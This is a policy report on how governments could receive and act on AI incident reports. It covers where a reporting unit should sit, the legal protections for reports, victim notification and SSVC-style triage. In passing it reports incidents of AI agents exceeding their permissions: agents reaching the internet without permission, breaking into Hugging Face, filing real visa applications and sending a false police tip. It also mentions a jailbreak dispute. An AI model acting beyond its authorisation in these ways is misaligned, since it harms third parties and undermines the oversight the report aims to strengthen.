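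The UK AI Security Institute has more money, but it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and depends on ministers. Britain also has no general AI incident reporting system for the institute to join. In *AI incident reporting*, a paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Shaffer Shane proposed that the department build one, starting with a pilot database. The department would focus first on the most urgent gap and might eventually collect the reports that all British regulators receive.

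Under that design, regulators would send reports to a central office with no power over companies, which reverses the usual worry about separation. The office could notice when a bank, a hospital and a benefits agency all had trouble with the same model. Shaffer Shane also wanted the government to report failures in its own use of AI. An office inside a ministry would then handle embarrassing reports about its own colleagues, which is a good argument for giving it some independence from ministers.

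### The fusion centre

In July 2026, Rebecca Hersman, a GovAI researcher who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, made the most detailed case for an intelligence-linked host. She began with the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 12 June the government forced the company to withdraw both models over what Anthropic called a narrow jailbreak, and access returned on 30 June. Hersman argues that the two sides improvised because they had no agreed facts and no procedure.

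She expects the next such dispute to be about biology, where a dispute would be more dangerous. Cyberattacks are common, and companies already have ways to exchange unclassified information about them. Biological attacks are rare, and much of what the government knows about who might attempt one is secret. Intelligence analysts cannot see what suspicious users do with a developer's model.

Her AI Threat Fusion Center would pass information both ways:

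1. A developer sends only material that bears on a threat, such as patterns of suspicious use, high-risk prompts and answers, findings about capabilities, or signs of foreign targeting. It keeps identifiable user logs and proprietary information.
2. Analysts combine this with secret intelligence and test the model in classified facilities.
3. The centre writes a version of its findings at a lower level of classification, known as a "tear line" product, so that more people can read it. In the most sensitive cases it admits a particular person to a particular secret once.
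4. The developer uses the result to adjust its safeguards, and agencies use it to look for the people behind the threat.

Hersman would forbid the use of shared threat data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. The centre would also take no part in collecting foreign intelligence, and companies would share in its governance. On paper, these rules address the main objections to housing the unit in an intelligence agency. She compares the centre to the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings several intelligence agencies together under written legal limits.

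Following the counterterrorism centre's example would complicate the firewall. That centre is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies that collect foreign intelligence. If the AI centre were there too, the firewall would separate it from people who report to the same director. Hersman does not choose a home for the centre and lists finding one among its first-day tasks.

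Many participants in a disclosure system would also struggle to deal with the centre directly. Hersman accepts that few company staff would have clearance and that those who did would all be US citizens. Foreign engineers, academics and employees reporting their employers would have difficulty, as would most of the hospitals and DNA manufacturers that might have to act on a warning.

These limits matter less because she does not want the centre to handle everything. It would start with biology and work alongside existing channels, filling a gap in classified sharing. That makes it a good annex to a reporting unit. The unit would receive reports from everyone, pass the few that need secret intelligence to the centre, and get back a version it could send to defenders.

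### Boards, laboratories and industry bodies

A new statutory board could avoid the weaknesses of existing agencies, because Congress could give its members fixed terms, deny it enforcement powers and require it to publish figures on its work. But it would start without staff, secure buildings or contacts, and might need years to acquire them.

Fixed terms also don't fully protect members from removal. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, although the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The unit's statute should therefore protect its files as well as its members, so that if a president replaced the whole board, the new members would face the same ban on releasing a report.

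A university or contract laboratory can hire good engineers and is hard for a politician to purge, but it can lose its funding when its contract ends. In April 2025 MITRE, the non-profit that runs the main public catalogue of software flaws for the US government, warned that its funding for the catalogue would run out the next day. Engineers all over the world use the catalogue to make sure they are discussing the same flaw. CISA extended the contract at the last moment, for 11 months. An AI unit on a similar contract would need a term of at least five years, with notice well before it ended.

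An industry body may be the option closest to happening in the United States. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, argues that self-regulation can work, but that safety and public trust also require collaboration with government and other groups.

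A self-regulatory organisation that worked well as a regulator might be a poor place to send reports. FINRA, the one for American stockbrokers, can fine and expel its members. An AI body with such powers would fail the test of separation from regulators, and the people judging a company's report might work for its competitors. An association without powers, like the Frontier Model Forum, avoids this but has little to offer an outside researcher or a hospital.

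The best available arrangement is probably a small statutory unit attached to a technical agency. It could borrow the agency's testers and laboratories but would have its own head, budget line and records. A fusion centre would handle the classified part. In the United States, NIST could provide the technical support if the law barred White House officials from reading individual reports on request. The EU could attach a unit to ENISA, which already runs the platform for reports of exploited software flaws, but it would have to hire specialists in biology and AI.

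### Who receives reports today

None of the current recipients looks much like that.

Among the laws now in force, California's SB 53 comes closest to separating the reporting unit from the regulator. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which prepares for disasters and cannot fine developers. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties in court. The office has good contacts with police, hospitals and utilities, and it houses the state's cybersecurity centre. It is also acquiring some expertise. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report on SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, now works there.

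But California lets the staff who receive reports share them with the separate staff who enforce the law. The office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, the governor, the legislature and the federal government. It must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. Nothing in SB 53 stops the Attorney General from using a report against the company that sent it, so a cautious lawyer would treat reporting to the office as reporting to the Attorney General.

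New York's RAISE Act instead places the unit inside a regulator. From January 2027, developers will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, while the state's Attorney General seeks penalties. The department has experience running such a system, having received reports of cyber incidents from financial companies since 2017. But it has also fined several companies over weaknesses that came to light after they reported a breach. The arrangement suits reports of serious harm, which companies would have trouble hiding, but gives them little encouragement to volunteer anything else.

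The EU's AI Office combines the roles more completely. It receives serious incident reports about the most powerful general-purpose models, supervises their developers and, since August, can enforce the rules. It has legal authority, public money and a growing technical staff. It is weaker on developers' trust and, to a lesser extent, political independence, because it is part of the European Commission. Combining the roles also does not guarantee a thorough inquiry. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation after an incident.

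### The Super Intelligence Force

The US federal government has no law that says who should receive these reports. Since October it has had the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, lists its leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the Department of War's head of research
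- Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office

They answer to President Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. When Trump named them on 4 October, the Force had no statutory authority, no budget and no place in the structure of government.

Anthropic still told the State Department about the visa applications within days, and gave the Force details of these and other incidents. The Force's leaders replied that reporting was "not optional" for any AI company. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) print the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and note that it did not cover what would happen to a company that did not report.

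Besides omitting penalties, the statement does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or name an office to contact. Companies must "fully cooperate with federal and state law enforcement authorities", but the statement does not limit what officials may do with the information they receive. The leaders also told Anthropic to be immediately and fully transparent with the public. That did little harm in this case, because the activity had stopped. But the same demand would leave no time for a private warning if it were applied to a dangerous capability that other developers had not yet checked for.

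The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), this began a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The Force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks. Michael's task is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

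By the eight criteria, the Force is strong on clearance and on reach within the government. Its leaders can get a response from a cabinet department, which OpenAI could not get from Services Australia. The Force has also shown that it can get companies to negotiate. On 3 December the six signatories of the White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. They also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord is still nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing in September but declined to join.

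On most other criteria the Force does badly. It has no enforcement powers, but Ferguson's agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the non-profit that examined the Hugging Face breach. Michael's department is in court against Anthropic. The director of national intelligence may have an interest in a capability that defenders would rather remove. The Force is also as easy to abolish as the Cyber Safety Review Board was, and companies do not know who would then get their reports.

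The Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, so it seems to recognise part of this problem. But this request is weaker than a law and does not bind state prosecutors or private plaintiffs.

A developer can now report to several federal bodies. Hoefer says the October guidance set up channels to NIST, the NSA and CISA for incidents and near misses, in addition to whatever channel Michael builds. The Treasury is also supposed to run a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and threats. Michael could quickly improve this arrangement by naming a single contact point outside his own department, staffed by people who do not work for the FTC or an intelligence agency, and publishing a list of everyone who will see a report.

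### Two channels

Governments can keep a strong regulator and still hear about near misses by giving the two jobs to separate offices. In a two-channel design, the law defines a short list of serious events that companies must report to the regulator. Companies may report everything else to a separate unit, which cannot punish anyone. The unit also gets a copy of the serious reports, because defenders need those warnings too.

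The serious list should contain events where somebody may have to give an order, or that an outsider has a right to know about. These include serious harm, theft of model weights, and uninstructed actions on other people's systems.

| Event | Regulator | Separate unit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet unintentionally in May | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
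| Anthropic's model files real visa applications | Yes | Yes |
| An attempt to steal model weights fails | No | Yes |
| An unreleased model passes the developer's highest danger threshold | A short notice | Yes, with the evidence |

Unreleased models are the hardest case. If the developer reports a dangerous capability only to the unit, nobody with the legal power to stop the release will know about it. But if the regulator receives every test result, developers have a reason to test less. A short notice that the model has passed the threshold lets the regulator ask what the developer plans to do, while the unit examines the evidence with defenders.

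The log of near misses also needs special treatment. The law could make it compulsory, as a broad reporting rule requires, but have companies send it only to the unit. The regulator could confirm that a company files its log on time without reading the entries.

Companies could misuse the softer channel to report events that belong in the stricter one. A company could describe a break-in as a near miss on the grounds that the agent only looked around. It could also send its most damaging documents to the unit first and then argue that they were confidential, as some American hospitals did.

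The invented figures from the earlier model show what it would take to discourage this. There, misfiling a breach with the separate unit would save a company $5 million. If *q* is the chance that somebody catches the misfiling and *F* is the penalty, the company has a financial reason to file correctly when

*q* × *F* > $5 million

The penalty would have to exceed $25 million if the chance of being caught were one in five, while $10 million would be enough if the chance were even. California's maximum of $1 million would be too low even if the state caught every case.

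Better detection would allow smaller penalties. The outside auditors that the six companies have promised to hire could help by sampling incidents from a company's internal records and checking where the company reported each one. Serious events are also easier to detect because outsiders can see them. Hugging Face, for example, would have announced its breach regardless of what OpenAI reported.

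The unit has to decide how to handle a report that belongs with the regulator. If it passed the report on without telling the company, it would lose companies' trust, but withholding the report would make it complicit in hiding the event. It should tell the company that the event looks reportable and give it a day to file. If the company does not file, the unit should tell the regulator only the date and type of the event. Pilots still file reports with NASA even though its rule for crimes and accidents is harsher.

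Two further rules would prevent most disputes. A report to the unit should never count as a report to the regulator. The unit's confidentiality should cover the report but not the underlying logs, which the regulator could still demand from the company. Companies that misjudge a borderline case in good faith should be able to correct the mistake without a penalty.

The design assumes that a regulator exists, but the US federal government has none for advanced AI in general, so for now the regulator's channel would lead to the states. Congress could set up the separate unit before settling the larger argument over federal regulation. SB 53 already allows California to accept reports made under a suitable federal scheme instead of reports under its own, which would spare companies some duplicate forms.

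### What belongs in the statute

Companies and employees decide whether to report based on promises about how the report will be handled. The statute should contain every promise they rely on, so that an official cannot change it after the report arrives. It should specify who receives the report, who may see it later, what they may use it for and which exceptions apply. It should also include the short list of serious events and the deadlines.

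The statute should also settle the points on which the unit's leaders have a conflict of interest or might face pressure. It should specify how the head is appointed and removed, how the unit is funded, and what it must publish each year, and it should ban using reports to plan offensive operations. It should also name the body that takes custody of the records if a later government closes the unit, and apply the same limits to that body.

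Internal rules are better for anything staff will need to change as they learn. The reporting form, severity scale, contact list and storage system could look different after a year of real reports. Internal rules can also cover how staff on loan from companies work at the unit, as long as the statute bars them from seeing a competitor's reports. The unit should publish these rules unless doing so would help an attacker.

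A legislature cannot foresee what an AI agent will do in 2029, and definitions written in response to the Hugging Face breach may miss the next kind of failure. The statute could let the unit add examples to the definitions after public notice. It could also let the unit tighten its confidentiality rules at any time but require the legislature's approval to loosen them.

Passing such a law would take time, and an executive order or an agreement between agencies could start a unit sooner. But companies would then file their first reports under promises that the next administration could withdraw. The statute should therefore protect reports filed before it passes, or the companies that came forward first would be the most exposed.

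## Writing the legal protections

A company lawyer reviewing a draft report may have half a dozen worries, and no single legal protection addresses them all. Confidentiality keeps a report out of the newspapers but does not stop a regulator who already has a copy from using it. A ban on regulatory use does not stop a customer from suing. Each protection also has a downside for the public, so a legislature should grant only those likely to change whether people report.

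### Confidentiality

Anyone, including a competitor, a journalist or someone planning an attack, can request US government records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers at least what a company customarily keeps private and gives the government under an assurance of privacy. Much of a developer's report would qualify. An academic's finding that a public model can help design a virus might not, because it isn't commercial. The law should therefore expressly exempt all reports to the unit.

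Confidentiality rules also need penalties for violations. The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects security information that companies volunteer to the government. An official who knowingly leaks this information can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job.

The state AI laws offer less protection. Only Congress can protect every copy of a report, because the public-records exemption in California's SB 53 does not cover a copy that California forwards to a federal agency or a report on the same event that the developer files in New York or Illinois.

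Secrecy makes it harder for the public to discover that officials ignored a warning. SB 53 lets developers black out trade secrets and security details in the safety documents they must publish, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years. The unit could follow the same rule when it publishes summaries, and release old reports once they are no longer dangerous.

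### Limits on official use

A use limit addresses the fear that a report will become evidence in an enforcement case, so it has to cover prosecutors as well as regulators. In November 2026, the Justice Department set up a group to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. According to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026), the group is also the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, which is demanding incident reports from developers.

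Keeping reports from regulators prevents some enforcement cases, because a regulator may never learn of a violation that appears only in a protected report. Regulators could still use anonymised findings to write rules.

HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* argues that the clearinghouse planned under Executive Order 14409 needs legal protections comparable to those in the 2015 cybersecurity act. HackerOne's business benefits when more people report, but the 2015 act is a sensible starting point because company lawyers already know it.

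### Limits in private lawsuits

An exemption from public-records law does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own copy of a report. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents prevents plaintiffs from obtaining the report or any drafts or messages created solely to prepare it, but every other record remains available to them.

Lawyers also worry that reporting could waive privilege. In most federal appeals courts, a company that shows a confidential legal memo to one agency loses the right to withhold it from anyone else. The 2022 law prevents this by stating that filing a report does not waive any privilege.

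If disclosure reports can't be used as evidence, an injured person may lose the clearest account of what went wrong. Federal courts already accept a similar loss under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident to prove negligence. Without that rule, a company might delay repairs. Plaintiffs can still use other evidence to show that the product was dangerous before the repair.

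AI developers' exposure to lawsuits is uncertain. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays when an agent causes damage or how careful a developer has to be. The company that deploys a model also shapes its behaviour and may share the blame. This uncertainty probably makes lawyers more cautious, because they can't put an upper limit on what an admission might cost.

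### Sharing among rivals

Competitors who exchange information may face an antitrust case. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them share cyber threat information but not prices, customer lists or future competitive plans. That distinction is harder to apply to AI capabilities, because a developer that warns its rivals about an unreleased model's ability to find software flaws also tells them what its next product can do.

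An antitrust exemption could harm the public by making collusion easier. The largest developers could agree to delay a release or cut off a smaller competitor, and call it a safety measure. The exemption should therefore cover exchanging warnings but not deciding together what to sell or when. Companies would need the exemption less often if most warnings went through the unit, which could remove the sender's name and commercial details. When a warning is urgent and one company calls another directly, the law could require the caller to send the unit a record within a day.

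### Reports that might break the law

Some findings are legally risky to share with anyone. US export rules can treat showing controlled technical information to a foreign colleague in California as an export to that colleague's country. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon design information can be secret from the moment it exists, even if no government employee produced it. A tester who gets such information from a model may have no clearly lawful way to keep or share it.

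An AI law could again start from the 2015 act, which allows companies to share threat information despite any other law, as long as they protect classified information. The AI law could let a finder hold dangerous material briefly and send it to the unit by a secure route. The permission should cover only the unit and any other recipients the law names, since otherwise someone could send secrets abroad and claim to be making a report.

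An executive promise of relief would be hard to believe now. Emil Michael has vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Outside researchers face a similar problem with the main federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. HackerOne points out that Executive Order 14409 directed the attorney general to prioritise cases under the act, and wants the enforcement guidance to clearly protect legitimate research. Since 2022, the Justice Department has instructed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But the department can withdraw that policy, and the policy may not cover someone who tests whether a model gives advice on weapons rather than looking for a security flaw.

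### Trade secrets

Developers fear that a leak will help their competitors and that reporting a trade secret will weaken their legal claim to it. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so the statute should state that filing a report does not waive that protection.

Companies may respond by marking every page as secret. They should have to mark particular passages and explain why each one is secret, and the unit should still be able to tell defenders about the danger itself. Kolt and colleagues suggest removing the developer's name from damaging information to protect its reputation, but there are so few developers that readers could often guess the name, so this helps mainly with routine lessons.

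Current laws provide some of these protections, but no law covers them all for AI reports.

| Protection | 2015 cybersecurity act | 2022 incident-reporting law | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from public-records law | Yes, including state law | Yes, including state law | In California only |
| Limit on regulators' use | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions | No |
| Private lawsuits | Bars suits over the sharing itself | Bars use of the report as evidence | No limit |
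| Antitrust exemption | Yes, for threat information | No | No |
| Relief from laws that restrict sharing | Broad, except for classified information | No | No |
| Trade secrets | Sharing waives no protection | Filing waives no protection | Officials must weigh the risk before sharing |

### The report and the conduct

Protecting a report means that officials and plaintiffs cannot use it against the company. Protecting the company's conduct goes further, because the company then escapes penalties for what it did, however the facts emerge. People often confuse the two in public debate.

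In May 2026, OpenAI staff noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. Suppose a law protecting near-miss reports had existed then, and the company had reported the problem to a separate unit in June. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, a regulator wants to prove that OpenAI knew about the problem beforehand. The regulator cannot use the June report or its drafts, but it can demand the May activity logs and the messages engineers sent each other at the time, question the staff who noticed, and get server records from Hugging Face. All of this evidence would exist even if OpenAI had never reported anything.

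The protection would matter more if the July attack had never happened. The regulator would then have had no reason to ask about May, so learning about the near miss would have meant letting OpenAI avoid any penalty.

A harder question is whether regulators may follow leads from a protected report. If they may, a report that identifies an incriminating log file is almost as damaging as a confession. But a ban on using leads can defeat a sound case. In 1987 Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress about secret arms sales to Iran, under a guarantee that prosecutors would not use the testimony. They tried to build their case without it, but in 1990 an appeals court set aside North's convictions because the televised testimony might have influenced trial witnesses.

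A separate unit makes this problem much smaller, because a regulator that has never seen a report can't have followed a lead from it. The law can therefore ban the use of leads from protected reports and require the unit to log everyone who reads one. A company that claims its report tainted a case would have to show that someone on the regulator's side had seen it.

### Conditions and exclusions

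A waiver of penalties should be conditional on the company reporting promptly, answering follow-up questions, preserving its logs and fixing the cause. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA already covers most of this. Under the guidance, as Hoefer describes it, developers should reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen controls before systems resume operation. A legislature could make those steps conditions of a waiver.

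Kolt and colleagues combine liability safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which they suggest regulator-approved auditors could help detect. For a voluntary scheme, they propose that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to the leading developers.

The usual exclusions are crimes, deliberate concealment and harm to identified victims. If an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, its actions may look like a crime even though nobody at the developer intended them, so a clause excluding any "criminal act" could remove protection from many of the control incidents the unit most needs to hear about. The clause should exclude only crimes that a person knowingly committed.

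A company should lose its waiver for concealment, even if it later reports. Concealment would include deleting logs, telling staff not to write things down, and sending a report the company knows is false. An honest mistake in an early notice should not count if the company corrects it.

If someone has been hurt or an intruder has taken their data, they should keep the right to sue, and the regulator should keep its power to impose penalties. The waiver would then mostly cover near misses and contained incidents.

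The report's confidentiality should be harder to lose than the waiver. A company that files four days late might reasonably lose the waiver and pay a fine, but its report should stay confidential. Otherwise, a lawyer who notices the missed deadline will advise the company not to file.

### When victims must be told

Confidentiality should never stop a company from warning the people its model has affected. In the Medicare, Philadelphia and State Department episodes, each affected agency needed to know that an AI model had acted on its system, and the unit's silence would have protected only the developer.

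The law could require the company to directly notify any identifiable party whose systems an agent entered, whose data the agent took, or who may be relying on something false the agent sent. The deadline could be 24 hours if the harm is continuing and 72 hours otherwise. If the company missed the deadline, the unit would send the notice itself.

The notice can be much shorter than the report. The Philadelphia police needed to know which tip was false and when it arrived, not what Anthropic's engineers thought had gone wrong. The recipient should be free to use the notice in court, because it would be of little use to victims if they aren't allowed to act on it.

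Anthropic's October disclosures show how direct notice and limited publicity can work together. The company gave notice late but in the right order, telling the Philadelphia police on 7 October and the State Department on 8 October before it reported publicly. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the public report on 9 October confirmed several incidents without naming the affected systems.

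A warning should sometimes be delayed, for example when police are watching an intruder who would see it or when the victim's email may be compromised. A senior official at the unit could approve a delay of a few days in writing, and it would lapse unless the official renewed it. Embarrassment to the developer should never be a reason for delay. A report to the unit should not excuse a listed company from telling investors what securities law requires.

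### The dispute in Washington

In the autumn of 2026, the US government argued about liability without clearly separating liability for reports from liability for conduct. On 21 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Bessent called the Hugging Face breach the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and said the labs could slow down whenever they wanted.

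Bessent refused to protect conduct. A rule that kept a near-miss report out of court would protect only the report, and OpenAI's managers would remain just as responsible for the breach. Whether to adopt such a rule is therefore still an open question, but a company that heard the interview had no reason to expect any leniency.

According to Aydogan, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure on 9 October and called it a national security obligation, but did not specify the consequences. Eastland sees the demand as part of a wider preference for existing liability law over new rules, which Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks shared. President Trump had gone further and said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand.

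On 12 November the Force discussed legal relief for operators of critical infrastructure, who might be able to report attacks and weaknesses "without fear of legal consequences", according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the Express Tribune. On a separate agenda item, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, but the story mentions no legal relief for developers.

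The Force's advice to agencies followed the same pattern. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an account by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, the Force recommended limiting regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, partly because existing security standards may be out of date. It also urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

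Some coverage described this advice as relief from AI liability, which could mislead a developer. If the advice had applied in July, Hugging Face might have benefited as the victim of an attack, but OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, would have had no clear claim to relief.

The White House memo of 7 December, which Geller covered, turned the idea into an instruction to encourage voluntary sharing. *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (The News International, 2026) says the request is aimed particularly at essential industries such as power, water, health and transport. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) describes the 12 months as the time agencies have to encourage reporting, whereas the November advice described them as the minimum period of leniency for companies. A company would need to know which is right before deciding whether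 to rely on the promise.

### What executive advice cannot do

Even a clear promise from the White House would leave large gaps in a company's legal protection. It cannot stop a customer from suing or a judge from ordering the company to hand over a report. State attorneys general, who enforce the AI laws in California and New York, can ignore it. A new president or agency head can withdraw it.

Twelve months is also short compared with the five years that federal agencies generally have, from the date of a violation, to seek a civil penalty. A company that reports during a lenient year could still face a case three years later, under an official who had not promised leniency.

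The 2015 act shields companies' defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*. Only a legislature can provide this protection, because a memo cannot repeal a wiretap law or cancel the private lawsuits that the law allows.

Executive advice still has some value because an agency can adopt it in a week, and a regulator that follows it for a year may persuade some companies to report. It works best for small matters where the agency is the only body likely to act. A careful lawyer will wait for a statute before advising a company to report anything that might end up in court.

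### GovAI's pilot

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. Companies would still have to admit independent investigators after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. They would also have to plan how to fix failures, and someone would follow up to check that the failures were fixed.

The combination partly answers Bessent's objection, since a developer would remain responsible for repairing the problem. But waiving penalties for serious harm would still leave the public to bear the consequences, so the pilot should cover only near misses and contained incidents.

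A company may hesitate to report a near miss if the report brings independent investigators, even friendly ones, into its offices. The pilot could reserve full investigations for near misses that might have caused serious harm, and give the investigators' interviews the same protection as the report.

It would also be hard to tell whether the pilot had worked. There are so few large developers that one bad month at one company could double the number of reports. A better test than counting reports would be to have auditors sample each company's internal records before and during the pilot and measure what share of near misses reached the unit. If the share rose from one in ten to one in two, the safe harbour would be worth continuing, though better monitoring or fear of the auditors could explain part of the rise.

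Reports filed under a pilot should stay protected after the pilot ends. Otherwise, the pilot would mostly measure how companies behave when they don't trust the promise of protection.

### A checklist of clauses

A statute for the unit would need at least these clauses:

1. **Coverage.** The protections apply to developers, evaluators, researchers, employees and suppliers, and to reports sent in good faith that turn out to be wrong.
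2. **Public records.** All reports are exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws, with a date for reviewing whether to release them.
3. **Leaks.** An official who knowingly discloses a report without authority commits an offence.
4. **Official use.** No regulator or prosecutor, federal or state, may use a report or leads from it against the person or company that filed it, except in cases of knowing crime or deliberate concealment.
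5. **Courts.** Plaintiffs cannot obtain the report or material created solely to prepare it. Logs, emails and other ordinary records remain available.
6. **Privilege and trade secrets.** Filing waives neither. Companies must mark and justify each claim of secrecy.
7. **Competition.** Rivals may exchange warnings but may not agree on prices, customers or release dates.
8. **Restricted information.** A finder may briefly hold controlled material and send it to the unit through an approved route.
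9. **Waiver of penalties.** It covers near misses and contained incidents if the company reports on time, cooperates, keeps its logs and fixes the cause.
10. **Victims.** Affected parties receive direct notice within a fixed time and keep their right to sue.
11. **Other duties.** A report to the unit does not replace a report that another law requires.
12. **Duration.** The protections last for the life of the report, even if the scheme expires or the unit closes.

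## Assessing a report and warning those who can act

Once a protected report arrives, the unit has to decide whether to believe it, whom to warn and when to tell the public. The most developed manual for such work is *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon. It describes disclosure as a loop in which people keep asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, until there is nothing more to do and no one else to tell.

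The guide is mostly written for cases where a supplier can fix the flaw, but CERT/CC has already encountered an AI problem that didn't fit that pattern. Carefully altered inputs could fool any classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) trained by gradient descent, a standard method of adjusting a model to reduce its errors. The inventors of gradient descent could not repair other people's products, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. Dangerous capabilities often present the same difficulty, so the unit has to look for people who can reduce the harm, even if they can't remove its cause.

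### The procedure

The steps below are in order, though the unit will often begin one before finishing the last. The times are suggestions for urgent reports.

1. Secure receipt. The finder sends a short first report through a protected channel. Any working method for reproducing the danger stays with the finder until the unit asks for it.
2. Acknowledgement. Within an hour, a named person confirms that the report has arrived and says when the finder will hear more. An automated reply is not enough.
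3. First triage. Within four hours, a duty analyst decides how urgent the report would be if it were true.
4. Verification. Specialists check the logs or repeat the test, starting with the cheapest check that could prove the report wrong.
5. Choice of defenders. The unit lists who can reduce the harm and what each of them needs to know.
6. Private warning. Each defender learns what to do, by when, and whom they may tell.
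7. Countermeasures. The developer restricts the model while defenders repair software, improve screening or prepare treatments.
8. Publication. The unit tells the public about the danger and how to guard against it.
9. Follow-up. The unit tells the finder what happened and checks whether the countermeasures worked.

The unit can send a first warning before it finishes verifying a report, as long as it states what is still uncertain. CERT/CC notes that each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently. For a dangerous capability, this could leave ten organisations holding the same hazardous method, so the unit should verify the report once and share the result.

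To choose defenders faster, the 2024 proposal would assign a lead agency to each danger in advance, such as CISA for cyberattacks and the health department for biological weapons. Each lead agency would run a standing group of agencies and companies, so that one message would reach all of them. Reports of threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the president and the National Security Council.

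### Ranking capabilities

CERT/CC ranks software flaws with a method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An analyst answers a few questions with words such as "one" or "multiple", and a decision tree turns the answers into an action. This is more useful to a busy office than a severity score out of ten, which does not specify an action.

Analysts using the version in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Vulnerability Coordination* decline a report, track it or coordinate a response. They ask whether the report is already public, whether anyone has contacted the supplier, whether the report is credible, how many suppliers the flaw affects and whether they are responding. They also ask how useful the flaw would be to an attacker and whether it threatens public safety. CERT/CC's general rule is to decline reports that are not credible, but its decision table makes an exception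 for a flaw that affects several suppliers, would be extremely useful to attackers and threatens public safety. An AI unit should copy that exception, because spending a few days on a false alarm does far less harm than ignoring a true report of that kind.

Other parts of the tree do not suit capabilities. CERT/CC is less likely to step in when only one supplier is involved, since that supplier can usually fix its own product. With a capability, the period when only one developer has it is the best time to warn defenders. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes that agency's own customised tree, so there is precedent for changing the questions. The 2024 proposal recommended a version for AI capabilities but did not write one. Four questions would cover most of what a unit needs:

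| Question | Less urgent | More urgent | Most urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How severe could misuse be? | Limited: under 10 deaths or local disruption | Serious: 10 to 1,000 deaths or regional disruption | Extreme: over 1,000 deaths or national disruption |
| Who else has the capability? | Nobody | A few other developers | Anyone, or a known hostile group |
| How long until wider access? | Over a year | Three to twelve months | Under three months |
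| Does a defence exist? | Yes, and it is in place | No | Yes, but few people have installed it |

The severity levels need to be defined with numbers because, as the 2024 proposal pointed out, "high" might mean ten deaths to one person and a thousand to another. They also need to distinguish between degrees of extreme harm. In CISA's *SSVC Calculator*, the worst level of harm begins at "multiple fatalities likely", which would put a fatal factory accident and a pandemic in the same category.

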